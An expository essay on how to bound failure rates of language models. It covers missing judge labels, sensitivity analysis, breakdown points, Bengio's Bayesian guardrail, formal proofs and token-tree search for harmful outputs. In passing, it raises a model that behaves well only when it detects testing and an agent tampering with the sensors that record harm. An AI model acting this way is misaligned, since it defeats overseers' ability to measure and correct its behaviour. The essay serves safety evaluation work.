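# Safety guarantees for language models: trading the strength of assumptions against the tightness of bounds

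## Why weaker assumptions give wider bounds

A safety guarantee for a language model is a statement that the model does a specified harm no more often than a stated limit. It consists of a claim (say, that the model gives working instructions for a nerve agent in fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests), the assumptions behind the claim, and a bound, which is the number or range of numbers that follows from those assumptions and the test data. The bound is usually on a failure rate, the share of inputs on which the model does the harm. Here p is the failure rate on the distribution from which the test inputs are drawn, and q is the failure rate on real users' requests in deployment.

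Estimating a failure rate from test results requires assuming that the tests resemble real use, that the labels on the outputs are right, and that any missing results look like the rest. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, the econometrician Charles Manski (2026) summarizes the general point as assumptions plus data give conclusions. Most of the theory for handling the assumptions comes from econometrics and the statistics of medical studies, which have long dealt with incomplete data.

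### Ungraded outputs

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 outputs from a model and passes them to a judge (a person, classifier or second model) to be labeled as harmful or harmless. The judge labels 900 of them, 40 as harmful. The other 100 get no label.

If the developer assumes that the ungraded outputs resemble the graded ones, the failure rate is 40/900, or 4.4%. Without any assumption about them, anywhere from none to all 100 could be harmful, so the rate lies between 40/1,000 and 140/1,000, or 4% to 14%. If u is the unknown share of ungraded outputs that are harmful, the failure rate is p = 0.9 × (40/900) + 0.1 × u = 0.04 + 0.1u, where u can be anything from 0 to 1. Manski derives the same bound for any outcome that is sometimes missing, and its width always equals the missing share, which is 10 percentage points here.

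Collecting more outputs does not narrow that range. With 900 graded outputs, the 4.4% carries a sampling error from having finitely many tests, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 3% to 6%. With 100,000 outputs, and the same rates of grading and failure, the interval shrinks to about 4.3% to 4.6%. The developer who assumes nothing still has a range of 4% to 14%, because the larger sample also contains 10,000 ungraded outputs. Econometricians call this range the identified set, meaning all the values of the unknown quantity that would fit both the data and the assumptions even with unlimited data. They call the quantity point identified if the set is a single value and partially identified if it is a range. In 1949, the economist Tjalling Koopmans distinguished the two kinds of uncertainty by imagining that the researcher already knows the full distribution of the observations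 and asking what would remain in doubt.

Unlabelled outputs are a problem in safety testing, and there is good reason to doubt that they resemble the labelled ones. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, describes a model judge that refused to score two of the six "safety" items regardless of the candidate model's answers. The evaluation software averaged the other four scores without flagging the gap. With a third of the items missing, the range for any pass rate in that category is 33 percentage points wide if we assume nothing about the missing scores. In *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how model judges react to rewording, one judge declined a quarter of the relevance items while another, given identical prompts, declined none. Rewording a prompt could also change whether a judge answered at all. *JudgeSense* therefore reports worst-case bounds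 beside the estimate from the answered items, and notes that these bounds are wide where refusals are common.

Epidemiologists have long done something similar. The reporting guideline *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* cites as a good example a study of oral contraceptives in which 25.7% of the patients who had died had insufficient data, compared with 3.4% of those still living. The investigators reran the analysis under two extreme scenarios, first assuming that all exposed patients with missing data had used one generation of pill, then that they had all used the other.

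### The law of decreasing credibility

In 2003 Manski named this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility. Under this law, an inference becomes less believable as its assumptions get stronger. If one assumption implies another, the weaker one is true whenever the stronger one is, so it is at least as easy to believe. It also rules out no more values than the stronger one, so the identified set is at least as wide. The law ranks assumptions only where one implies the other, so it can't establish whether "the judge is 95% accurate" is more believable than "the ungraded outputs resemble the rest". It also doesn't provide a measure of credibility, which Manski treats as subjective and perhaps impossible to define (he notes that the Oxford English Dictionary defines "credible" and "believable" by each other).

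Manski complains that researchers mostly choose strong assumptions without admitting that this makes their conclusions less credible. He calls this "incredible certitude", meaning exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions. One form is wishful extrapolation, where an analyst uses untenable assumptions to apply a finding from one setting to another. Another is dueling certitudes, where two camps make contradictory exact predictions from different assumptions. He blames incentives, since scientists reward strong novel findings and the public wants unequivocal advice. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) makes the same criticism of both sides of the American climate debate. A developer with a release date to meet is under much the same temptation to report a single reassuring percentage.

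Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, traces the bounding of regression coefficients under measurement error to Corrado Gini in 1921 and Ragnar Frisch in 1934. In 1954 William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey proposed a worst-case treatment of surveys in which some people do not respond. Cochran later backed away from it because the resulting figures were too large to be useful. Systematic work on such bounds began with Manski's papers of 1989 and 1990, and the name "partial identification" caught on only in the early 2000s.

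Cochran's objection that weak assumptions can produce bounds too wide to be useful is still the main one, and it is fair. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, found that for panels of model judges whose errors may depend on one another, several plausible-looking weak assumptions leave the identified set at 0 to 1. The usual reply is that the no-assumptions bound is a starting point. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) adds a modest assumption by treating a language model's guesses at the missing outcomes as "weak shadow variables". A shadow variable tracks the missing outcome without influencing whether the outcome goes missing, and the method does not need the guesses to be very accurate. In a partly simulated customer-service dataset, this cut the average width of the bounds by about 89%. That reduction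 depends on the added assumption, which researchers still have to defend.

### Smoking and the hidden gene

Sensitivity analysis, a second tradition, starts with a precise conclusion that rests on a suspect assumption and is used to find how wrong the assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a review of open problems in causal inference, names a 1959 paper by Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues as the first and arguably most successful application of sensitivity analysis.

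By the late 1950s, several studies had found that smokers died of lung cancer at about nine times the rate of non-smokers. The statistician R. A. Fisher objected that some gene might cause both the craving and the cancer. Nobody could rule this out, so Cornfield and his colleagues calculated how much more common such a gene would have to be among smokers if smoking itself had no effect. The ratio of cancer rates between smokers and non-smokers would equal the ratio of gene frequencies if only carriers ever got lung cancer, and would be smaller otherwise. To produce a ninefold difference, the gene would therefore have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, which is impossible if more than one in nine non-smokers carry it. *Semiparametric sensitivity analysis* (2021) quotes their 1959 paper as saying that "no such agent has been found or suggested".

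Zhang and Small (2026), in *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies*, repeat this argument with a later study by Cuyler Hammond, which matched 36,975 heavy smokers to men who had never smoked regularly. The mortality ratio was 9.17, with a 95% interval from 5.04 to 18.28. Allowing for sampling error as well as the gene lowers the required ratio from nine to five. Fisher was partly right, since geneticists have found variants on chromosome 15 that affect both smoking and lung cancer. But at a fixed level of smoking, carrying two copies multiplies the odds of cancer by only about 1.7.

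Starting in 1987, Paul Rosenbaum turned the idea into a general method. His sensitivity parameter, Γ (gamma), is a number that says how far an assumption may be violated. If Γ = 1, two people matched on everything a study measured had equal odds of being the smoker. If Γ = 2, a hidden factor may have made one person's odds up to twice the other's. For each Γ, the analyst finds the hidden factor that would most weaken the conclusion and recomputes the p-value, the probability of a result at least this lopsided if smoking had no effect. *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (2026) describes the data Rosenbaum used to demonstrate this: 122 matched pairs in which exactly one person died of lung cancer, the smoker in 110 pairs and the non-smoker in 12. If smoking were harmless, the chance that the person who died was the smoker could be at most Γ/(1 + Γ). At Γ = 5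 that is 5/6, and 110 out of 122 is still too many to attribute to chance at the usual 5% level, but at Γ = 6 it no longer is.

A conclusion can be wrong even if only a large violation of its assumptions would overturn it. In 1976 Ewan Cameron and Linus Pauling compared 100 terminal cancer patients who took vitamin C with 1,000 similar patients who did not, and found that the first group lived about 160 days longer, with a 95% interval from 100 to 220. Zhang and Small observe that a hidden difference would have had to account for at least 100 days of survival to overturn this finding. The groups did differ in the stage of their disease, which the investigators had not adjusted for. A critic found evidence that doctors had declared the vitamin C patients terminal much earlier in their illness, and randomized trials later found no effect. The calculation gives the size of the violation that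 would overturn a conclusion, but judging whether such a violation is likely requires knowledge of the subject.

### Breakdown points and frontiers

The ungraded outputs can connect the two traditions. Suppose the rate of harm among the ungraded outputs is within a factor of k of the rate among the graded ones, where k is a sensitivity parameter. Ignoring sampling error, the identified set grows with k as follows.

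| Assumption about the ungraded outputs | Failure rate p |
|---|---|
| Same rate of harm as the graded (k = 1) | 4.4% |
| Within a factor of 2 | 4.2% to 4.9% |
| Within a factor of 3 | 4.1% to 5.3% |
| Within a factor of 10 | 4.0% to 8.4% |
| None | 4% to 14% |

Reading the rows from the bottom up corresponds to what Molinari describes as partial identification, in which the analyst begins with the data alone, adds assumptions one at a time, and records how much each one narrows the bounds. Reading from the top down corresponds to sensitivity analysis. The rows are the same, but the starting point affects which assumptions get attention. An analyst who starts at 4.4% can easily stop after weakening the assumptions only slightly, while one who starts at 4% to 14% has to argue for every assumption added.

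The conclusion that p is at most 5% holds as long as no more than 10 of the 100 ungraded outputs are harmful. That is a rate of 10%, against 4.4% among the graded outputs, so the conclusion follows up to k = 2.25. This value is the breakdown point, the smallest violation of an assumption at which the conclusion no longer follows. The weaker conclusion that p is at most 10% has a higher breakdown point, k = 13.5.

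Joel Horowitz and Manski formally defined the breakdown point in a 1992 working paper, *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, and then in the 1995 journal version, *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*. They considered a dataset in which some records are wrong and nobody knows which. Suppose 30% of the records show some property and at most 10% of all records are erroneous. The true share then lies between 20% and 40%. If the analyst also assumes that errors are independent of the true values, the range narrows to between 22% and 33%. They defined the breakdown point as the largest error share at which the bound still excludes the ends of the scale. Here it is 30%, since with that many errors the true share could be zero. Jörg Stoye later extended the idea to any claim about the unknown quantity, which is the sense used here.

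A conclusion can look robust or fragile depending on the scale used to measure violations of its assumptions. *Robustness to Missing Data* (Ober-Reynolds, 2024) measures the difference between seen and unseen cases by how well the outcome would predict which cases go missing, on a scale from 0 to 1 (the squared Hellinger distance). The intuition is that nonresponse is more worrying in a survey about arrest records than in one about television. On that scale, the breakdown point for the 5% claim is about 0.006. The same conclusion therefore tolerates more than a doubling of the harm rate but fails if harmfulness predicts missing labels even very slightly. Both descriptions are correct. Harm is rare in this example, and a rare property cannot predict much about anything, so a small number on the second scale is not by itself a sign of fragility.

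Guarantees usually rest on several doubtful assumptions. Masten and Poirier (2019), in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, handle two by giving each a sensitivity parameter and plotting one parameter against the other. At the origin, both assumptions hold exactly. The area around it, which they call the robust region, contains the combinations of violations under which the conclusion still follows. The edge of this region is the breakdown frontier, which shows how much an analyst must strengthen one assumption to relax the other and keep the conclusion.

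Their worked case concerns young people in northern Uganda, some of whom armed groups had abducted as child soldiers, and the effect on later wages. They assumed that, among people of the same age group and household size, abduction was unrelated to what a person would have earned. The average wage effect kept its sign only while the chance of abduction varied with potential earnings by no more than about 4 percentage points. To judge whether 4 points is a lot, they checked how far the estimated chance of abduction moved when they left out a variable they had measured. Leaving out age moved it by up to 6 points and leaving out household size by up to 4, and after allowing for sampling error they concluded that the finding was not robust. They used the frontier for a second claim, that at least half of people earn more if not abducted. This claim also needs the assumption that people keep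 the same rank in the wage distribution either way. With both assumptions in force, the estimate was 67%, well above half. If the first assumption held exactly, the claim still held with about a quarter of the population breaking the rank assumption, but once the first was off by 3 points, it required everyone to satisfy the rank assumption.

### Loose bounds and sharp ones

A bound can be wide because the data and assumptions allow nothing narrower, or because the analysis behind it is loose. In the ungraded-outputs example, the range from 4% to 14% is sharp because each value in it corresponds to some possible labelling of the missing outputs, so narrowing it requires more data or another assumption. The range from 0% to 20% is also valid, since it must contain the true rate, but it is wider than necessary. Better mathematics may narrow a loose bound like this without making it less credible,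 so it helps to find out which kind a wide bound is before giving up on it or adopting a stronger assumption.

In an example from Manski, three clinicians treat patients with the same illness. Because some outcomes are missing, the data only bound the survival probability for each clinician's patients: 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.5 to 1. If it is credible that survival is equally likely with all three, the common probability must lie in all three intervals, so the sharp bound is 0.5 to 0.6. The second and third intervals determine this bound, even though the first is the narrowest. Each clinician's own interval is still valid under that assumption, but it is looser than the sharp bound.

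Sharp bounds are often hard to compute, so researchers frequently use what Molinari calls an outer region, a set that contains the sharp region and possibly more. If the outer region lies below the threshold in the claim, the sharp region does too. Researchers can also use a strong assumption to tighten bounds without making their validity depend on it. Ji, Lei and Spector (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects*, use a statistical model of the outcomes to tighten their bounds in randomized experiments. If the model is accurate, the bounds approach the sharp ones. If it is badly wrong, the bounds are wider than necessary but still valid in large samples.

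Loose bounds can also hide a false assumption. If the third clinician's interval had been 0.65 to 1, no single value would fit all three intervals, and the data would refute the assumption of equal survival. An analyst who looked only at the first clinician's interval would never find out. Masten and Poirier (2020) stress in *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models* that a refuted set of assumptions cannot be true, but one that the data do not refute may still be false. The overlapping intervals in Manski's example could have come from three clinicians whose patients survive at different rates, such as 0.45, 0.55 and 0.9.

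## Stating the claim and listing its assumptions

The 4% to 14% range for the ungraded outputs applies to one batch of 1,000 outputs. People usually want a guarantee about the model in use, and the wording of that guarantee matters as much as the arithmetic.

Suppose a developer claims that its model "will not help anyone make a nerve agent". No data could bound the failure rate until the developer says what counts as help (complete working instructions, or one useful step) and whose requests count (only those of ordinary users, or also those of someone who has spent a week looking for a way around the refusals). The developer also has to say which version of the model the claim covers, which safeguards are running, and how long the claim lasts. A usable version might read: "From January to June, version 3 of the model, with its output filter on, will give complete working instructions for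 a nerve agent in fewer than one in a million responses on the public chat service." This claim doesn't cover a company that licenses version 3 without the filter, and it no longer applies once version 3.1 comes out.

### Responses, users and deployments

The claim about version 3 concerns the failure rate per response. If that rate is p and failures are independent, the chance that n responses are all harmless is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Suppose p is exactly one in a million, and 5,000 users make 2,000 requests each over the six months.

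| Unit of the claim | Responses | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| One response | 1 | 0.0001% |
| One user | 2,000 | 0.2% |
| The whole deployment | 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

The right unit for the failure rate depends on the harm. For rude answers, the rate per response or per user probably matters. If a single set of instructions could kill thousands of people, the rate per deployment matters, and keeping it under 1% would require a rate per response of about one in a billion.

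The 99.995% figure assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful, since one user who finds a trick will probably use it repeatedly. The expected number of failures is np, or 10, with or without independence, but if failures cluster, the chance of at least one is lower. With no assumption about dependence between failures, that chance could be anywhere from one in a million (if all the responses fail together or none do) to 100%. The one-in-a-billion target doesn't require independence, because the chance of at least one failure can never exceed np.

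### Three kinds of assumption

After writing down the claim, the developer can list the assumptions it depends on. The developer can make some of these assumptions true by design. For example, if a random number generator picks the test requests from last month's log, the sample is random because of how it was drawn. The developer can test other assumptions with data, such as the assumption that the judge is accurate. If no available data can test an assumption, the developer can only argue that it is plausible.

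For each assumption, the list should also record whether the bound would be too high or too low if that assumption were false. A bound that is too high may keep a useful model off the market, but one that is too low lets people rely on a model that is more dangerous than they think.

| Assumption | What can support it | Error in the result if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The test requests are a random sample of last month's | Design: random selection | Too low if testers picked routine requests, too high if they picked suspicious ones |
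| Users get the same model and filter that the developer tested | Design: freezing the version | Too low if the filter is off |
| The judge catches every harmful output | Data: experts recheck a random sample | Too low |
| Failures are independent | Data, in part: looking for clusters | Chance of any failure usually too high |
| The model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it | No data before launch | Too low if it behaves better in tests |
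| Requests through June will resemble last month's | No data until June | Too low if attackers find new tricks |

An assumption that can't be tested before launch may become partly testable afterward. Yoshua Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, warns that an AI system might recognize that it is being tested and behave well only during the test. Before launch, nobody can compare the model's behavior in tests with its behavior among users. After launch, logs allow some comparison, but only for the period they cover.

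Data may also be too limited to test an assumption precisely enough. Suppose experts recheck 300 outputs that the judge passed as harmless and find no harmful ones. The share of harmful outputs among those the judge passes could still be about 1%, ten thousand times the rate in the claim about version 3.

A developer can sometimes replace a doubtful assumption with one that can only overstate the risk, such as assuming that every ungraded output is harmful. If the judge labeled the other outputs correctly, the resulting failure rate is at least as high as the true rate for that batch.

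### A Bayesian bound on harm

Bengio calls ordinary safety tests "spot checks" because they test an AI on special cases to evaluate its risk in general. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) bounds the probability of harm from each action separately. The aim is to build a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI system proposes and blocks it if the probability of harm is above some limit.

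The true probability depends on how the world works, which nobody fully knows, so the guardrail keeps a list of theories, each of which gives probabilities for everything the system might observe and for harm. Each theory starts with a prior weight, its probability before any data, which Bayes' rule updates to a posterior weight as observations arrive. Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. Averaging their views could let the majority outvote the one member who sees the danger. Always following the most pessimistic member would be safe, but a very implausible theory could then block everything, so the method also considers how plausible each theory is.

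The stronger result assumes that the observations are i.i.d. (independent draws from one unchanging distribution). It also assumes that the theories are distinct and countable (they could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), and that the true theory is among them with a prior weight above zero. For a proposed action, the guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior weight by the probability of harm it predicts, and picks the theory with the largest product. After some number of observations, N, the true probability of harm is never higher than the one the chosen theory predicts.

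The proof uses the fact that, with i.i.d. data, the true theory eventually has the largest posterior weight and keeps it. From then on, any theory with a larger product must predict a higher probability of harm. Suppose the true theory has 60% of the weight and gives an action a 2% chance of harm, while a rival has 30% and gives it 10%. The products are 0.012 and 0.03, so the guardrail uses the rival's 10%, which is above the true probability. Before that point, the guardrail can underestimate the harm. If the true theory has 10% of the weight and predicts a 10% chance of harm, and a rival has 90% and predicts 2%, the products are 0.01 and 0.018. The guardrail then uses 2% when the true probability is 10%. The theorem doesn't give the value of N, so a developer can't tell whether the system has passed that point.

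The i.i.d. assumption is also unrealistic, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, because an agent that learns will change what it does, and so what it observes. Without the assumption, the true theory may never have the highest posterior weight, but its weight is unlikely to fall very far. If w is its prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − ε its posterior weight never falls below εw. They explain this by comparing the reciprocal of the posterior weight to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. The chance that such a price ever rises to 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20, since otherwise someone could expect a profit by buying at the start and selling if the price got that high.

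The true probability of harm is therefore at most the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm, divided by εw. This bound is usually loose. If ε is 5% and w is 1 in 1,000, dividing by εw means multiplying by 20,000, which can give a bound far above 100%.

The better bound uses a shortlist of theories. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than εw, then with probability at least 1 − ε the true theory stays on the shortlist at every step. As long as it does, the highest probability of harm predicted by any theory on the shortlist is at least the true probability.

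Since nobody knows which theory is true, nobody knows w, and in practice it is a sensitivity parameter. A developer who sets α at 0.001 and wants 95% confidence has a guarantee only if the true theory started with more than 2% of the prior weight. Lowering α to one in a million reduces the required weight to 1 in 50,000. But it also adds theories that predict more harm to the shortlist, so the bound goes up and the guardrail blocks more harmless actions.

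### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tried their guardrails on a toy problem small enough for exact calculation. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten arms of a slot machine. Ten yes-or-no features describe each arm, and a hidden string of ten zeros and ones determines which features increase the reward. Each arm's rewards vary randomly around its average. If a single reward exceeds a threshold, set at roughly the best arm's expected average, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The agent gives all 1,024 possible strings the same prior weight, so w is 1/1,024, and 95% confidence requires an α below about 0.00005. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 choices each.

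With α close to 0, the shortlist guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little. With α close to 1, it blocked little and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a simpler guardrail that averages over all the theories, and sometimes it led to both more explosions and less reward. The experiment also included a guardrail based on the i.i.d. theorem, although the theorem's assumptions were false here. That guardrail was overcautious, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a guardrail will be too cautious rather than too permissive when its assumptions are violated.

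At larger values of α, the shortlist's estimate was at least as high as the true probability of harm considerably more often than the theorem requires. But that success rate was an average over all actions, and most of the overestimates came from less dangerous ones. For actions with a true 50% chance of an explosion, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. A developer could have correctly claimed that the estimates were usually high enough, even though they usually weren't for the actions where this mattered most.

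It also mattered that the limit on harm applied to each action rather than to the whole sequence. One guardrail had the unfair advantage of using the true theory, but many explosions still occurred when it allowed actions with up to a 10% chance of harm. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of causing an explosion, has a 93% chance of causing at least one.

### Is the true theory on the list?

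In the slot-machine experiment, the true theory was on the list because the experimenters put it there. Outside such a toy world, nobody can be confident that the list includes the true theory. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, it would be very hard to get models and data accurate enough to prove strong guarantees about AI systems in the real world.

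*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that the Bayesian bound is circular, because checking that the list contains a theory that is right about harm would require showing that the system's model of the world is adequate, which is the original safety problem. The automated filter of the forum LessWrong rejected the note as written with a language model's help.

The objection is partly right, because no data can confirm that the list is long enough to include the truth. But including the truth on a list is easier than identifying it, and the theorem bounds harm without requiring anyone to identify it. A developer can also lengthen the list, but this spreads the prior weight over more entries. With twenty yes-or-no features instead of ten, w would fall from about one in a thousand to about one in a million, and α would have to fall in proportion.

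The note also says that the bound guarantees nothing if the true theory is missing from the list. Bengio and colleagues point out that, with i.i.d. data, the posterior weight then typically settles on the listed theories closest to the truth. This probably helps less than it seems to, because "closest" here means best at predicting the observations as a whole, and a theory can predict ordinary events very well while being badly wrong about a rare disaster.

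They also describe a case where data can't distinguish the true theory from a false one. Suppose one theory correctly predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the sensors record harm. As long as the sensors work, the theories make identical predictions. If the agent tampers with the sensors, the records will favor the wrong theory. They suggest setting α very low, so that both theories are likely to stay on the shortlist until the first tampering. If tampering is a harm under the true theory, the guardrail could then block it.

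Bengio and colleagues list several other open problems. They ask how to limit the guardrail's overcaution, how to compute the posterior weights and find a cautious theory quickly enough, and how to work with partial theories when a full theory of the world would be too large. They also ask how to turn a rule about harm written in ordinary language into something with a probability, and how to correct for errors in a learned estimate, including loopholes the agent might find. Bengio hopes that more computing power will make the estimates more accurate, so that safety could improve as AI systems become more powerful. More computing power would help with the calculations, but it would not establish that the true theory is among those considered.

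### Provable safety modulo assumptions

A developer can also make a much narrower claim. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* defends a near-term use of formal proofs, in designing cars that do not cause accidents, and does not argue that proofs can make AI safe in general. One reader objected that safety in an open world can't be proved, since new kinds of vehicle keep appearing and pedestrians, dogs and kangaroos are hard to predict. The reader suggested the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions" (in mathematics, "modulo" means "apart from") and proposed measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. The post's author then added "Modulo Assumptions" to the title.

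Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a guarantee with this kind of explicit scope. The company's model Claude wrote formal proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library arbitrary input to look for crashes. The proofs show that for every input under 64 MB, the test program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. They assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor.

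Within that scope there are no failures, so the claim needs no failure rate and has no sampling error. It does not cover a larger file, a second thread or a function that none of the tests call. Claude also patched some bugs along the way, so the proof doesn't apply to the older version, which many people may still be running. But users can check their file sizes and thread counts, whereas nobody can check in the same way whether the true theory is on a guardrail's list.

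A valid proof can still be about the wrong thing, because a proof checker confirms only that a theorem follows from its definitions and axioms (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026, *The proof is in the spec*). Tolmach and Klaus describe an AI tool that was given a deliberately false step to translate into formal language, "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51" (the right answer is 45). The tool made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false statement became provable. In another case, researchers asked Claude for a formal description of the code that keeps copies of a data store, etcd, in agreement. Claude returned essentially the published textbook algorithm, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Anthropic's proofs are less exposed to such errors because they are about the compiled programs themselves and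 take their claims from existing tests.

A proof also depends on the assumption that its checker is correct, because a faulty checker can accept a false claim. Anthropic used a checker called Rocq. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean, another widely used checker, that made a tiny bogus proof of the theorem appear valid. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. The software underneath a verified program can also fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that running a verified version of the compression library zlib on a large number of test inputs exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the code that Lean programs need to run. The proof about zlib had assumed that the runtime was correct.

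## Bounding a failure rate from test results

A proof can rule out every crash in a piece of compiled code because "crash" has an exact definition. Harmful advice has no such definition, so a developer who wants to bound how often a model gives it has to run the model many times and count the failures. How low the bound can be depends on the variety of requests as well as the number of tests, since ten runs of one request can reveal much less than one run each of ten different requests.

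### Independent tests

In the simplest case, the developer draws n requests at random from the distribution that the claim is about, runs the model once on each, and labels every output correctly. (Correcting for judges' mistakes takes a separate calculation.) If the failure rate is p, the chance of x or fewer failures is the sum, for k from 0 to x, of C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k tests fail. This chance falls as p rises. The Clopper-Pearson bound, which Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934, is the value of p at which the chance falls to 5%. If the failure rate were higher than the bound, x or fewer failures would have less than a 5% chance of occurring.

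If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on p of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), with 95% confidence. The bound is close to 3/n, or about 0.3% for 1,000 tests without a failure. Showing that fewer than one response in a million contains nerve-agent instructions therefore takes about three million tests if none fail, and each failure raises the number needed.

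| Failures seen | Bound after 1,000 tests | Tests needed to support one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 0.47% | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 0.63% | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 1.0% | 10.5 million |

The more familiar formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is useless when the tests find no failures. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0% however many tests the developer ran. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies such intervals for large samples, but *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) objects to them for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions. For rare harms, even many thousands of tests may be too few, because the approximation also needs a fair number of failures.

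The 5% also applies only to a single planned round of testing. A model with a 0.3% failure rate passes 1,000 tests without a failure about 5% of the time. If a developer responds to each failed round with a patch that has no effect and then tests again, the chance that at least one of ten rounds has no failures is about 40%.

### A floor from the generation tree

Clopper and Pearson's method can give a lower bound too, but it is zero when the tests find no failures. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can give a lower bound above zero even for failures that ordinary sampling would almost never produce. The method applies to one fixed prompt at a time, so p here is the chance that the model's response to that prompt is harmful.

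A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The possible responses therefore form a tree, in which each branch is a choice of token and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities along its path. The probabilities of all the harmful responses add up to exactly p. The tree is far too large to search completely, but adding up the probabilities of the harmful responses that a search finds gives a lower bound on p.

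This floor is valid however the search found the harmful responses. Nazeri and colleagues took 64 harmful and 64 harmless sample responses to the prompt, averaged the model's internal activations over each group, and used the difference between the averages as a "harmful direction". Their program extends the branches that point most strongly in that direction and aren't too improbable. Nobody has to prove that the direction tracks harm, because a poor guide only makes the search miss harmful responses, which leaves the floor lower but still valid. More searching can only raise the floor, whereas a Clopper-Pearson interval jumps upward each time a new sample turns out to be harmful.

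The floor depends on three assumptions. The searcher must know the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't reveal. The judge's labels must be right. And a harmful partial response must stay harmful however it continues, which is reasonable for bomb instructions but less so for a threat that the next sentence attributes to a character in a novel. This last assumption saves a lot of computation, because the program can count every continuation of a harmful beginning without generating it.

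A similar search could give a ceiling on p, but rarely a useful one. Suppose a search has found harmful branches with a total probability of 0.3% and complete harmless responses with a total of 60%. The unexplored 39.7% could all be harmful, like the ungraded outputs in the earlier example, so p lies between 0.3% and 40%. To lower the ceiling to one in a million, the search would have to complete harmless responses that make up at least 99.9999% of the probability. It can't stop partway through a response that has been harmless so far, because the rest may be harmful. Each long response is also very improbable. If a model gives its most likely next token a probability of 90% at every step, even its most likely 128-token response has a probability of only about 1.4 in a million. The exception is a model that almost always gives the same short refusal, because a few branches could then cover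 nearly all the probability.

Nazeri and colleagues tested four prompts on two small open models, allowing each method about 1,000 generated tokens. They varied the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. The table gives the highest floor they found for each prompt, with the ceiling from ordinary sampling at the same settings. Their ceilings are slightly higher than the formula above gives because they split the 5% between the two ends of the interval.

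| Prompt | Model | Floor from the tree | Clopper-Pearson ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredients of an explosive, for "peaceful purposes" | Phi-4 | 3 in 100 trillion | 28% |
| Ingredients of the same explosive, for a bomb | Llama 3.2 3B | 6 in 10 million | 4.9% |
| Software for breaking into a neighbor's Wi-Fi | Llama 3.2 3B | 4 in 100 million | 9.2% |
| Best ways to rob a bank | Llama 3.2 3B | 1.3 in a million | 10% |

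Ordinary sampling found no harmful response to any of the prompts, so its floor was always zero. The ceilings are high because 1,000 tokens allow only about a dozen to a hundred responses. The gap between floor and ceiling is still very large, and for the bomb prompt the ceiling is about 80,000 times the floor.

The floors were much lower at the lowest temperature, and the floor for Phi-4 was zero. For one prompt, the search also found an odd token, "IAA", that was consistently among the model's ten most likely options. The model rarely produced it, but harmful content followed when it did. A tester drawing a few thousand random responses would probably never have seen this.

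For the first three prompts, the judge was a keyword check that counted a response as harmful if it contained any of three words. One Wi-Fi response that it counted as harmful warned that hacking is illegal and then named a general-purpose networking tool. The result is therefore a lower bound on how often the model uses those words, which isn't quite the same as how often it helps a criminal.

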